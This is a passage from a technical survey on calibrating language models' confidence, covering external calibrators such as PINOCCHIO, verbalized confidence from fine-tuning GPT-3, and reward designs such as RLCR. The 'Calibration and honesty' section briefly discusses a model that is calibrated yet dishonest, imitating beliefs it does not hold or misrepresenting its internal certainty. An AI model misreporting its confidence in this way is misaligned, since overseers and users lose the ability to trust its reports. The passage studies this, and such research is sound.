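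### Measuring how answers change when the prompt changes

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, also trained a calibrator on labelled answers, but its input describes how the target model behaves on a question. They asked each question many times and altered the text in ways that should not affect the answer. If the answer changed anyway, the model was probably unsure. There were five ways of getting varied replies:

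- repeating the same prompt with different methods of choosing the next token
- paraphrasing the text by machine-translating it into French and back
- changing the order of sentences that contain names
- repeating one of those sentences several times
- deleting common words such as "the" and "are"

In the paper's illustration, a model reads a passage about the Normans and has to say which country Normandy is in. It answers France, Iceland, Denmark or Norway, depending on the alteration.

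For each of the five, the researchers collected five replies and computed two numbers: how many different meanings the replies had and how much their wording overlapped on average. To get an eleventh number, they split a long answer in two and had another model judge whether the halves contradicted each other. This number matters little for question answering, where most prompts asked for fewer than five words.

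A logistic regression then turned the eleven numbers x₁ to x₁₁ into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

Training fits only the weights w and the constant b, so 1,000 labelled answers were enough. With 250, the AUROC fell by at most 0.07.

Pedapati and colleagues tested this on four target models, including GPT-4, and four sets of questions. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96, which was 0.02 to 0.14 higher than the best of seven other methods in all 16 combinations. The ECE was never above 0.06. Giving the other methods the same number of queries hardly changed their results, so the gain didn't come from extra queries. Some of it may come from training the regression on labeled answers to the same set of questions, since the other methods mostly applied a fixed formula. On summaries written by BART, an older model, the AUROC was only 0.57.

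The method needs about 25 replies per question, while APRICOT needs only the original answer. Using 15 replies instead lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.03. A target model that makes the same mistake every time will still get a high confidence. The numbers also measure the spread of all the replies rather than how well one reply agrees with the rest, so "France" and "Denmark" would get the same confidence if the model gave both as answers to the same question.

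The regression's input contains nothing specific to one target model, so a regression trained on one model's answers can work fairly well on another's. One trained on Llama 2's trivia answers reached an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's, compared with 0.96 for one trained on GPT-4's own. Pedapati and colleagues suggest that one calibrator per set of questions might serve many models, though they expect transfer between sets of questions to be harder. PINOCCHIO, a later calibrator, learns from the answers of many target models at once.

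## One calibrator for many models: PINOCCHIO

Each APRICOT calibrator serves one target model, so five target models require five calibrators and five sets of labelled answers. Because Mistral 7B could predict LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that one strong model might instead estimate confidence for many others, including commercial models that return only text. Hayes, Pal and colleagues tried this on a larger scale in *Pinocchio* (2026). Their calibrator, PINOCCHIO, was released in September 2026 and learned from the answers of seven models at once.

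### How it works

PINOCCHIO is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that accepts text and images, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters that leave the original weights unchanged. The input contains the question, the target model's answer and the line "Is the answer correct? (i) No (ii) Yes". Two optional tags name the target model and the benchmark, the standard test that the question comes from.

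PINOCCHIO computes one logit, z(i), for the token "i" and another, z(ii), for the token "ii". A softmax over the two gives the confidence:

confidence = e^z(ii) / (e^z(i) + e^z(ii))

The confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.88 when z(ii) is higher by 2. Both logits come from PINOCCHIO itself, so the method works even when the owner hides the target model's token probabilities. Training minimised log loss on this single token and took two to three hours on four GPUs.

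The hard part was finding enough mistakes to train the calibrator on, because strong models now get most questions right on many popular tests. Hayes and colleagues therefore looked for benchmarks on which such models score between 20% and 80%. They collected 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which use images. Four of the target models were strong (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) and three were weaker (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). Image questions were a good source of mistakes. Adding them to 1,000 text answers in the training data also raised the calibrator's AUROC on text questions from 0.730 to 0.789.

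A program labeled answers on 15 of the benchmarks as correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference, and GPT-5-mini labeled answers on the other five. GPT-5-mini was also one of the target models, so it graded some of its own answers. An audit found borderline grading in only 18 of 12,972 labels. Refusals and empty replies counted as wrong, which gives any calibrator a few easy cases.

### Better ranking, worse calibration

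The main test used 1,953 answers to questions that were not in the training data:

| | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Answer length | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| Stated confidence and answer length combined | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
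| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| PINOCCHIO | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct confidence scores after they are produced, like the histogram binning described earlier. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The judge, GPT-5-mini without extra training, estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer.

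PINOCCHIO separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the other methods in the table, with an AUROC of 0.863 against 0.649 for the best of them. (Elsewhere the paper gives PINOCCHIO's AUROC as 0.856 to 0.88.) Jev, a commercial decision model that accepts only text, scored 0.666 on the text questions, a little better than those other methods, while PINOCCHIO scored 0.868 on the same answers.

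PINOCCHIO is less impressive on calibration, although Hayes and colleagues describe it as well calibrated. Its ECE of 0.107 is lower than the 0.299 of raw stated confidence, but simple corrections reduce the ECE of stated confidence to 0.034 or 0.009. This comparison slightly favours stated confidence, because the researchers fitted the corrections on half of the test answers and did not correct PINOCCHIO's output in the same way. When they corrected its output with 100 labelled answers from each of three target models, its average ECE fell from 0.096 to 0.064.

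Corrected stated confidence is also close to Method A in the earlier example, which gave every answer the same confidence. About half of the test answers were right, so a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy would have a Brier score of about 0.25. Isotonic regression lowers the score for stated confidence to only 0.231, while PINOCCHIO scores 0.164.

Even so, most answers would need checking. If a company wanted 90% of the answers it released without review to be correct, PINOCCHIO's confidences would let it release 27% to 35% of all answers this way, depending on the target model. For 95% accuracy, it could release 14% to 21%.

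### What the confidence depends on

Some of PINOCCHIO's AUROC comes from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. In the test set, the target models were right on 17% of the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, and on 88% of the questions from MMMU, a college-level test with images. Ranking the test answers only by the average accuracy on their benchmark would give an AUROC of about 0.75, higher than any of the simpler methods reached. Within single benchmarks, PINOCCHIO's AUROC averages 0.793. It ranges from 0.958 on LiveBench, a mixed test of maths, coding and reasoning, to 0.557 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

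Without the tags that name the target model and the benchmark, PINOCCHIO's AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowers it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name seems to matter more. People who ask their own questions have no benchmark name to supply, so 0.813 is probably a better guide to what they can expect.

To check that PINOCCHIO uses the answer as well as the question, Hayes and colleagues tested it on 397 questions that some target models had answered correctly and others had not. A calibrator that considered only the question would give every answer to it the same confidence, so its AUROC within each question would be 0.5. PINOCCHIO averaged 0.726. It could have done this by learning which target models are strongest, since the tag gives the model's name, so the researchers also put each answer under the other models' names. PINOCCHIO still distinguished correct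 answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.705.

To test whether PINOCCHIO merely picks up on hedging, they also deleted phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" from every answer, which changed the AUROC by less than 0.002. Inserting such phrases lowered the average confidence by about 0.06 and the AUROC by either 0.006 or 0.019, as the paper gives different figures in two places. So explicit hedges have a small effect.

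It is less clear what PINOCCHIO does respond to. It probably doesn't solve the problems itself, because a text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters does as well as the one with 8 billion (0.861 against 0.859), and a model that small could hardly solve expert-level problems. More likely, correct and incorrect answers differ in ways it can detect without solving the problem. This would fit some of its failures. On image questions, it sometimes gives high confidence to a plausible-sounding answer that misdescribes the picture. When Hayes and colleagues used it to judge single steps in a chain of reasoning, its AUROC was only 0.53.

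PINOCCHIO also cuts every answer to 800 characters, or roughly 130 words. Reasoning models often write far more than that, so the cut can remove the conclusion. The loss seems small on these benchmarks. Raising the limit to 1,600 characters increased the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.869, and raising it to 3,000 brought no further improvement. With a limit of 200 characters, the AUROC was 0.790.

### New target models

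Hayes and colleagues then tested PINOCCHIO, without the model tag, on thirteen models whose answers were not in its training data. The AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after PINOCCHIO was trained, it was 0.804 on a sample of 380 answers.

This transfer depended heavily on the weaker models in the training data. A calibrator trained only on the four strong models had an average AUROC of 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding GPT-5-mini's answers raised it to 0.778, and adding those of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. Each addition also made the training set larger, but size alone can hardly explain the first increase. The four strong models had already supplied more than 19,000 answers, and in another experiment 5,000 were enough to reach 96% of the full training set's AUROC.

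The probabilities transferred much less well than the ranking. The researchers measured calibration on four unseen models with public weights, before and after a correction based on 100 labelled answers:

| Target model | AUROC | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
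| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

Without correction, PINOCCHIO's ECE is 0.2 to 0.3, about as bad as that of raw stated confidence in the main test, so its probabilities are badly misleading if taken literally. Correcting them with a hundred labels removes most of the error. This works because PINOCCHIO still ranks the answers well, so the correction only has to estimate how often answers at each confidence level are correct.

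PINOCCHIO has more trouble with new subjects than with new models. Leaving five benchmarks at a time out of the training data hardly changed the AUROC on them, but similar benchmarks stayed in. For instance, the researchers removed one visual maths test but kept two others. When they left out whole domains, the ECE on those domains was 0.271. A correction using about 100 labels reduced this to 0.050, but the AUROC had also fallen, and this kind of correction cannot restore it. Hayes and colleagues advise further fine-tuning in such cases. This also requires labelled answers, which are hard to get for tasks that no program or judge model can grade, such as open-ended advice. The training data is also entirely in English.

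### Comparison with repeated sampling

Sampling several answers to the same question needs no labels, so a trained calibrator is worth building only if it does clearly better. Hayes and colleagues drew ten answers from LLaMA 3.1 8B to each of 700 hard questions, 100 from each of seven benchmarks. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.477 and semantic entropy 0.476, both slightly worse than chance. The best of the other sampling methods reached 0.574, and PINOCCHIO reached 0.811. Drawing 40 answers instead of ten did not improve semantic entropy's result, and LLaMA's own token probabilities gave an AUROC of at most 0.521.

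The same semantic entropy code reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. On hard problems, a model can repeat the same wrong reasoning in every sample. The same pattern appeared with two other models, Granite 4.1 30B and Devstral 2 24B. The best sampling methods had AUROCs of 0.588 and 0.553 on these models, while PINOCCHIO had 0.806 and 0.836.

The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because the comparison again pools easy and hard benchmarks. LLaMA solved 53 of the 100 LiveBench questions but only two of the 100 from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Ranking LLaMA's answers by how well the other target models had done on each benchmark would give an AUROC of about 0.73 without using the answers. Sampling methods don't have this information. When the AUROC is calculated separately for each benchmark and then averaged, PINOCCHIO scores 0.745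 and the best sampling method 0.632. A method that samples answers to reworded questions beat PINOCCHIO on SimpleQA and on a set of olympiad maths problems, but LLaMA got only eight of those 200 questions right, so these two results are weak evidence.

### Other ways to share a calibrator

Before PINOCCHIO, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had also trained one calibrator on several models' answers, in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on eight models' answers to MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and compared it with eight separate calibrators, each trained on one target model, using the same total amount of data. The shared calibrator had a better AUROC for all eight models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825, and both approaches had an ECE of about 0.025.

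The shared calibrator's probabilities also transferred to new models, unlike PINOCCHIO's. For Phi-3-mini, a model outside the training data, the shared calibrator had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.026 and 0.853 for a calibrator trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. One likely reason for the difference from PINOCCHIO is that the test questions still came from MMLU. When Xiao and colleagues applied the shared calibrator to TriviaQA, its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a calibrator trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA calibrator. Correcting it with 5% of the TriviaQA labels, or roughly 700 answers, reduced its ECE to 0.031. Another reason may be that PINOCCHIO learned mostly from recent, powerful models, and the four models in the table above are much weaker.

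Xiao and colleagues also investigated why sharing a calibrator works. If a model had special information about its own mistakes, it should predict them better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama's answers were correct, and Qwen did better, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen can answer more MMLU questions correctly, which helps it spot errors. With the answers hidden, the two were almost equal, at 0.753 and 0.747. So a calibrator loses little by being a different model from the one it evaluates, and it gains from being able to answer the questions itself. PINOCCHIO's size, by contrast, made no difference, perhaps because its questions are too hard for a calibrator of either size to answer.

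A shared calibrator can also compare the target models' answers with one another. Xia and colleagues gave BERT several models' answers to the same question, so that it could take disagreement between them into account when estimating confidence in each answer. This version did better than single-model calibrators when training used ordinary log loss. But the best results overall came from single-model calibrators trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to the cases that the calibrator gets most wrong. Using several models also requires generating several answers to every question.

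Pedapati and colleagues found with their regression that much simpler calibrators can transfer too. The 2026 paper *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* applies the idea to tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, such as detecting toxic text. It trains one calibrator on three models with public weights and tests it on four others, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In August 2026, Mbacke and colleagues instead trained their classifier, described earlier, separately for each target model and each set of questions. This gives up transfer but achieves good calibration, with an ECE between 0.007 and 0.040 on three GPT-4.1 models. The simplest alternative, rescaling the model's stated confidence with a single fitted number, is often just as good, with a lower ECE in five of twelve comparisons.

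On SimpleQA, the rescaling reduced the ECE of GPT-4.1's stated confidence only from 0.325 to 0.183, compared with 0.040 for the classifier. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.782, but this required 20 extra answers to every question. With only one answer and the stated confidence, its AUROC fell to 0.667. PINOCCHIO had an AUROC of 0.773 on SimpleQA from a single answer, though for different target models.

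## Fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence: Lin, Hilton and Evans

With an external calibrator, one model answers and another estimates the confidence. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to do both by writing a confidence such as "61%" after its answer. They believed this was the first time a language model had learned to express calibrated confidence in its own answers in words. BlenderBot had only learned to match its tone to a probability from a separate network.

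### Three kinds of probability

The experiment compared three ways of getting from GPT-3 a probability that its answer is correct:

- Verbalized probability is a number or word that the model writes after its answer. GPT-3 had to learn this through fine-tuning.
- The answer logit is a normalised version of the probability that GPT-3 gives to the text of its answer. It needs no training.
- The indirect logit is the probability of the token "True" when the researchers add "True/false:" after the answer. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for this on right-or-wrong labels. PINOCCHIO's training later used a similar question.

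The answer logit works badly when a question has many correct answers. One test question asks for any prime number below 208, of which there are 46. A model that chose evenly among only these primes would give each one a probability of about 2%, although every one is correct. The other two kinds of probability avoid this problem because they estimate the chance that the answer is correct, but only the verbalized kind works without token probabilities.

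### CalibratedMath and its labels

Lin and colleagues created CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks whose questions and answers are generated by a program. Arithmetic makes it harder for a model to give accurate confidences by copying how sure people sound, because GPT-3 was much worse than people at questions like 2 × 3 × 7, even though it beat most people on a computer security quiz.

The tasks fall into three groups. GPT-3 trained only on the first:

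| Group | Tasks | Example | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract (training) | 7 | What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? | about 26% |
| Multi-answer (test) | 6 | Name any prime number smaller than 100? | about 58% |
| Multiply-divide (test) | 8 | What is 515 mod 8? | about 18% |

(The accuracies are derived from the scores of a constant confidence in the results below.) To stay calibrated on the two test groups, the model therefore has to be much more confident on Multi-answer questions than it was in training, and slightly less confident on Multiply-divide questions. The content also changes, since the training questions include no primes, multiplication or division.

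Each task splits into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of the 109 sub-tasks in the training group, for roughly 10,000 examples, and recorded GPT-3's answers. They labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on the sub-task it came from.

Suppose GPT-3 gets 61 of 100 subtractions of one kind right. All 100 answers then get the label 61%, including the 39 wrong ones. The training text for one of the correct answers would be the question 952 − 55, the answer 897 and "Confidence: 61%".

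Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can be poor for some questions, such as 10 × 10. GPT-3 finds most two-digit multiplications hard, so the correct answer, 100, might get a low confidence even though this one is easy. If GPT-3 got 15% of two-digit multiplications right, the label would be 15%, and its squared error on this answer would be 0.85², or about 0.72. The labels would still be calibrated over the whole sub-task, like Method A's constant 0.7 in the earlier example. The main training set has no multiplication, but an easy three-digit addition like 100 + 100 has the same problem.

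Lin, Hilton and Evans stopped training early because the labels gave the model's accuracy on each sub-task, not whether each answer was right. If a sub-task has two questions and the model answers one correctly, both labels are 50%. A model that stated 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would be perfect, but further training on the labels would push it back towards 50%. The researchers therefore tracked the squared error between the model's stated confidence and the actual right-or-wrong results. They ended training after about 2,700 examples, when this error stopped falling, even though the model was still matching the labels more and more closely.

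### Results on the two test groups

Lin and colleagues report the Brier score and the MAD, their version of calibration error. Lower is better for both. The constant baseline gives every answer the same confidence, the one that worked best on the training questions.

| | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: MAD | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, as a number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
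| Answer logit | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Indirect logit | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| Verbalized, as a word | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |

On Multi-answer, the stated numbers did clearly better than the other methods, partly because the others did so badly. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would have produced a Brier score of 0.25, better than either logit method, because both gave confidences that were far too low on these easier questions. The stated numbers were also too low, but by less.

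On Multiply-divide, the stated numbers instead have a worse Brier score than both logit methods and the worst MAD in the table. They do no better than the constant, which doesn't depend on the question. Lin and colleagues conclude that verbalized probability generalizes reasonably well to both groups, but the stated numbers do so only on Multi-answer.

The last row shows somewhat better results, from a version in which GPT-3 chose one of five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points. The researchers used the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" because they worked very slightly better than "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". This version beats both logit methods on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide it beats the constant's Brier score but still trails both logit methods. Changing the output format moves the scores enough to suggest that the ranking of the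 methods is fragile.

They also swapped the groups and trained on Multiply-divide. The model's stated numbers then had a Brier score of 0.170 on Add-subtract, about the same as the indirect logit's 0.173 and worse than the answer logit's 0.155. On Multi-answer they scored 0.363, a little better than the answer logit's 0.374 but much worse than always stating 50%. Confidences above 50% had hardly appeared in training, and the fine-tuned model seems to write a number such as 96% only if it has seen exactly that number as a label. A training set with few high labels therefore prepares the model poorly for easier questions.

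### Fifty examples instead of fine-tuning

GPT-3 could also learn the task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For each test question, the researchers put up to 50 random Add-subtract examples in the prompt, each with GPT-3's answer and the label. With a fixed set of examples, GPT-3 tended to copy the most recent one. Its confidences were clearly poorly calibrated with few examples, began to improve at 25, and with 50 were almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model's.

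This is surprisingly little data, about a 50th of the amount used for fine-tuning. But this version needs access to token probabilities, because the researchers averaged GPT-3's five most likely tokens, weighted by probability, instead of using the confidence it wrote. For the fine-tuned model, the same averaging changed the Brier score of stated numbers only from 0.220 to 0.215 on Multi-answer. The researchers note that averaging makes more difference when there are few examples.

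### What GPT-3 might have learned

Lin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that fine-tuning only taught GPT-3 to write out its answer logit. Stated confidence did better than the answer logit on Multi-answer, and on Multiply-divide the errors of the two methods correlated only moderately across sub-tasks. The second reason is stronger, because the answer logit is at a disadvantage on Multi-answer. The probability there is spread over many correct answers, so another method could beat the answer logit without having better information.

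Another possibility is that GPT-3 learned surface cues, such as that sums with long numbers are hard. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe on embeddings of each question and answer, to see whether GPT-3 had useful information before it learned to state a confidence. They compared both with the version that uses words:

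| | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: MAD | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, as a word | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Surface cues | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Probe on embeddings | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

The regression on surface cues does clearly worse than GPT-3 on Multiply-divide but has almost the same Brier score on Multi-answer. The comparison also somewhat favors GPT-3. Most of the operations in the test groups never appeared in the training set, so the regression could not learn how hard they are, whereas GPT-3's pretraining data had already covered multiplication and primes.

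The probe does fairly well on Multiply-divide, and a trained two-dimensional projection of the embeddings separates right from wrong answers reasonably well. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had features related to its chance of being right, and that fine-tuning taught it to express them. This would also explain why 50 examples were nearly enough. The embeddings came from a different version of GPT-3, fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, but the researchers expected similar results from the original.

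None of this establishes that GPT-3 has self-knowledge, because an embedding of "What is 8 * 64?" and its answer can reflect how hard the question is for language models in general. The experiments described earlier tested self-knowledge more directly. Xiao and colleagues found no advantage for a model judging its own answers, and they saw similar trends without training and in other model families. Kadavath and colleagues found only a small advantage.

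Newer work supports the more modest claim that models contain usable information that their stated confidence does not reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read well-calibrated information about accuracy from a model's hidden states, but that the model's stated confidence lies along a nearly unrelated direction. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy rises from 0.04 for confidence stated in words before training to 0.73 for the output of a linear probe after training. Part of the rise may come from the change of format.

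### Calibration and honesty

Lin and colleagues present their experiment as a step towards honest models. They call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. If such a model had mistaken or malign internal states, people could find out by asking it. When they announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they related it to Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a project on getting models to report what they know.

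Lin, Hilton and Evans note that a model could be calibrated and still dishonest in this sense, by imitating a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share. They think this is unlikely for GPT-3 if it is well calibrated on diverse questions. The weak results on Multiply-divide make that argument less convincing, and so do the labels. The labels train GPT-3 to report how hard a type of question is, so even if it internally represented "10 × 10 = 100" as certain, it would learn to state a low confidence. That would be a misrepresentation by the paper's own definition.

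### Finer labels

Later researchers mostly kept the idea of fine-tuning and changed the label. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used one label per question. They added "I am sure" to the training example if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. These two levels are too few for anyone who needs a probability. The example always contained the reference answer, so some examples paired a correct answer with "I am unsure". They measured average precision, which is higher when a model gives its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons on single tasks, though some of the gains were under half a point.

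Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, objected that questions in the same group are not equally hard. They sampled 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions and set the confidence of a correct response by the share of samples that agreed with it, on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4 compared the samples and wrote a short explanation of what the model was unsure about, which they added to the training text. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

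They also tested group labels like those of Lin and colleagues, using clusters of similar questions. On questions like those used in training, group labels had a slightly lower error than SaySelf without its reinforcement learning (0.360 against 0.370), but SaySelf did better on four of five other sets. Their error measure favours extreme confidences because it averages the absolute difference between each confidence and its label (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Questions with no answer in the given text showed a problem with group labels more clearly. The model trained on group labels had an average confidence of 0.299 on both answerable and unanswerable questions, while SaySelf averaged 0.741 on answerable questions and 0.496 on unanswerable ones.

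The share of samples that give an answer may not match the probability that the answer is right, so Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, corrected the shares with isotonic regression before turning them into five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". On MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B's AUROC was 0.743 after this training, compared with 0.548 when they asked the untrained model for its confidence, but its accuracy was lower, at 53% compared with 61%. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B in this way failed, and the training worked only after a later change to the plan.

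It is also possible to do without an estimated confidence as the label. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used only whether each answer was right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). If qᵢ is the probability that the model writes i% as its confidence, training minimises

Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

This is the expected Brier score over the confidences the model might write. "10 × 10 = 100" would count as correct, however hard other multiplications are. Across five sets of questions, the average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B.

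### CogAlign: counting how the wrong answers are spread

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that even the share of correct samples leaves something out. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times seems firmly convinced, while one that gives ten different wrong answers seems to be guessing, yet both have a share of zero. Their label, CogConf, also uses the entropy H of the wrong answers. H is zero if they all mean the same thing and log 10 if ten answers all differ. With s for the share of correct answers and a for the share of replies like "I don't know", the label is:

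- if none of the ten is correct: 0.25 × (1 − a) × (1 − H / log 10)
- if at least one is correct: s + 0.25 × (1 − s) × H / log 10

In the second case, "I don't know" counts as one more kind of wrong answer. Four invented cases show the effect:

| Ten sampled answers | Share correct | CogConf |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Four correct, six times the same wrong answer | 0.4 | 0.40 |
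| Four correct, six different wrong answers | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The last two rows make sense for a model that normally gives its most likely answer. With six different wrong answers, the correct one is the most common, so the user will probably see it. The first row is harder to defend, because the model is almost certain to be wrong but the label is higher than for scattered guesses. The label reflects how firmly the model seems to hold a belief, while users need to know how likely the belief is to be true.

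CogAlign is the method that trains a model to state this label. Unlike the other methods in this section, it uses reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for stating a confidence close to CogConf and a bonus for a correct answer. Li, He and colleagues compared it with Rewarding Doubt, which uses log loss as the reward, and with a version of their own method that uses only the share of correct answers. These are average results on two sets of questions like those used in training:

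| | Llama 3 8B (ECE / AUROC) | Mistral 7B (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.265 / 0.594 | 0.273 / 0.610 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.098 / 0.621 | 0.153 / 0.627 |
| Share of correct answers only | 0.102 / 0.614 | 0.148 / 0.702 |
| CogAlign | 0.075 / 0.642 | 0.078 / 0.727 |

Accuracy stayed about the same. On four unfamiliar sets of questions, CogAlign had a lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt in six of eight comparisons. One exception was sports questions with Llama, where CogAlign's ECE was 0.140 and Rewarding Doubt's was 0.075. CogAlign also had a lower ECE than the simpler label in seven of the eight comparisons, but the difference was 0.003 or less in three of those.

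Li, He and colleagues then tested the model on questions it always got wrong, with widely scattered answers. Training lowered its average confidence on these from 9.3 out of 10 to 5.4, but only from 9.9 to 9.1 on questions it always got right. No other method they tried produced as large a gap between the two groups. The formula gives the always-wrong questions a label of at most 0.05, so a stated confidence of 5.4 out of 10 is still far too high.

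Another weakness CogConf shares with group labels is that it gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same target. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this by averaging the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question with the answer's own label, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the success rate is 40%, a correct answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, and the average target over all attempts is still 0.4. The model learns to state its confidence after both correct and wrong answers, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only of the correct ones.

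This supervised training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on maths problems from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799. On general questions, which were not in the training data, the ECE also fell, from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC dropped from 0.657 to 0.612. The model was less overconfident on these questions, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Wang and colleagues therefore use the supervised stage as preparation for reinforcement learning. With both stages, the AUROC on the general questions was between 0.630 and 0.739, depending on the reward.

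## Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibrated confidence: RLCR

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program can check the answers.

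That reward does not encourage a model to express uncertainty. If the model has a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Stated confidence does not affect the reward, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model states 5% confidence or 100%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way, and it stated a confidence of 85% to 100% on practically every question. They then designed a reward that also depends on the stated confidence, and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

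### Correctness minus squared error

The RLCR reward is the correctness label y minus the squared error of the stated confidence q:

reward = y − (q − y)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. (The earlier proof for the Brier score used the letters the other way round.) The expected reward is p minus the expected Brier score:

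p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (p − q)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². With p = 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for stating 1.

Since p² grows with p, the answer most likely to be correct also has the highest expected reward. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has 30%, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09 when the model states those chances as its confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so it never earns more than an honest attempt.

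On hard questions, however, RLCR adds little reward for improved accuracy. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.03 under RLCR. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives another way to understand the formula. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t. An accepted answer is worth 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong, and a rejected one is worth 0. Adding up this value over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and doubling it, gives exactly the RLCR reward:

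2 × ∫₀^q (y − t) dt = 2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²

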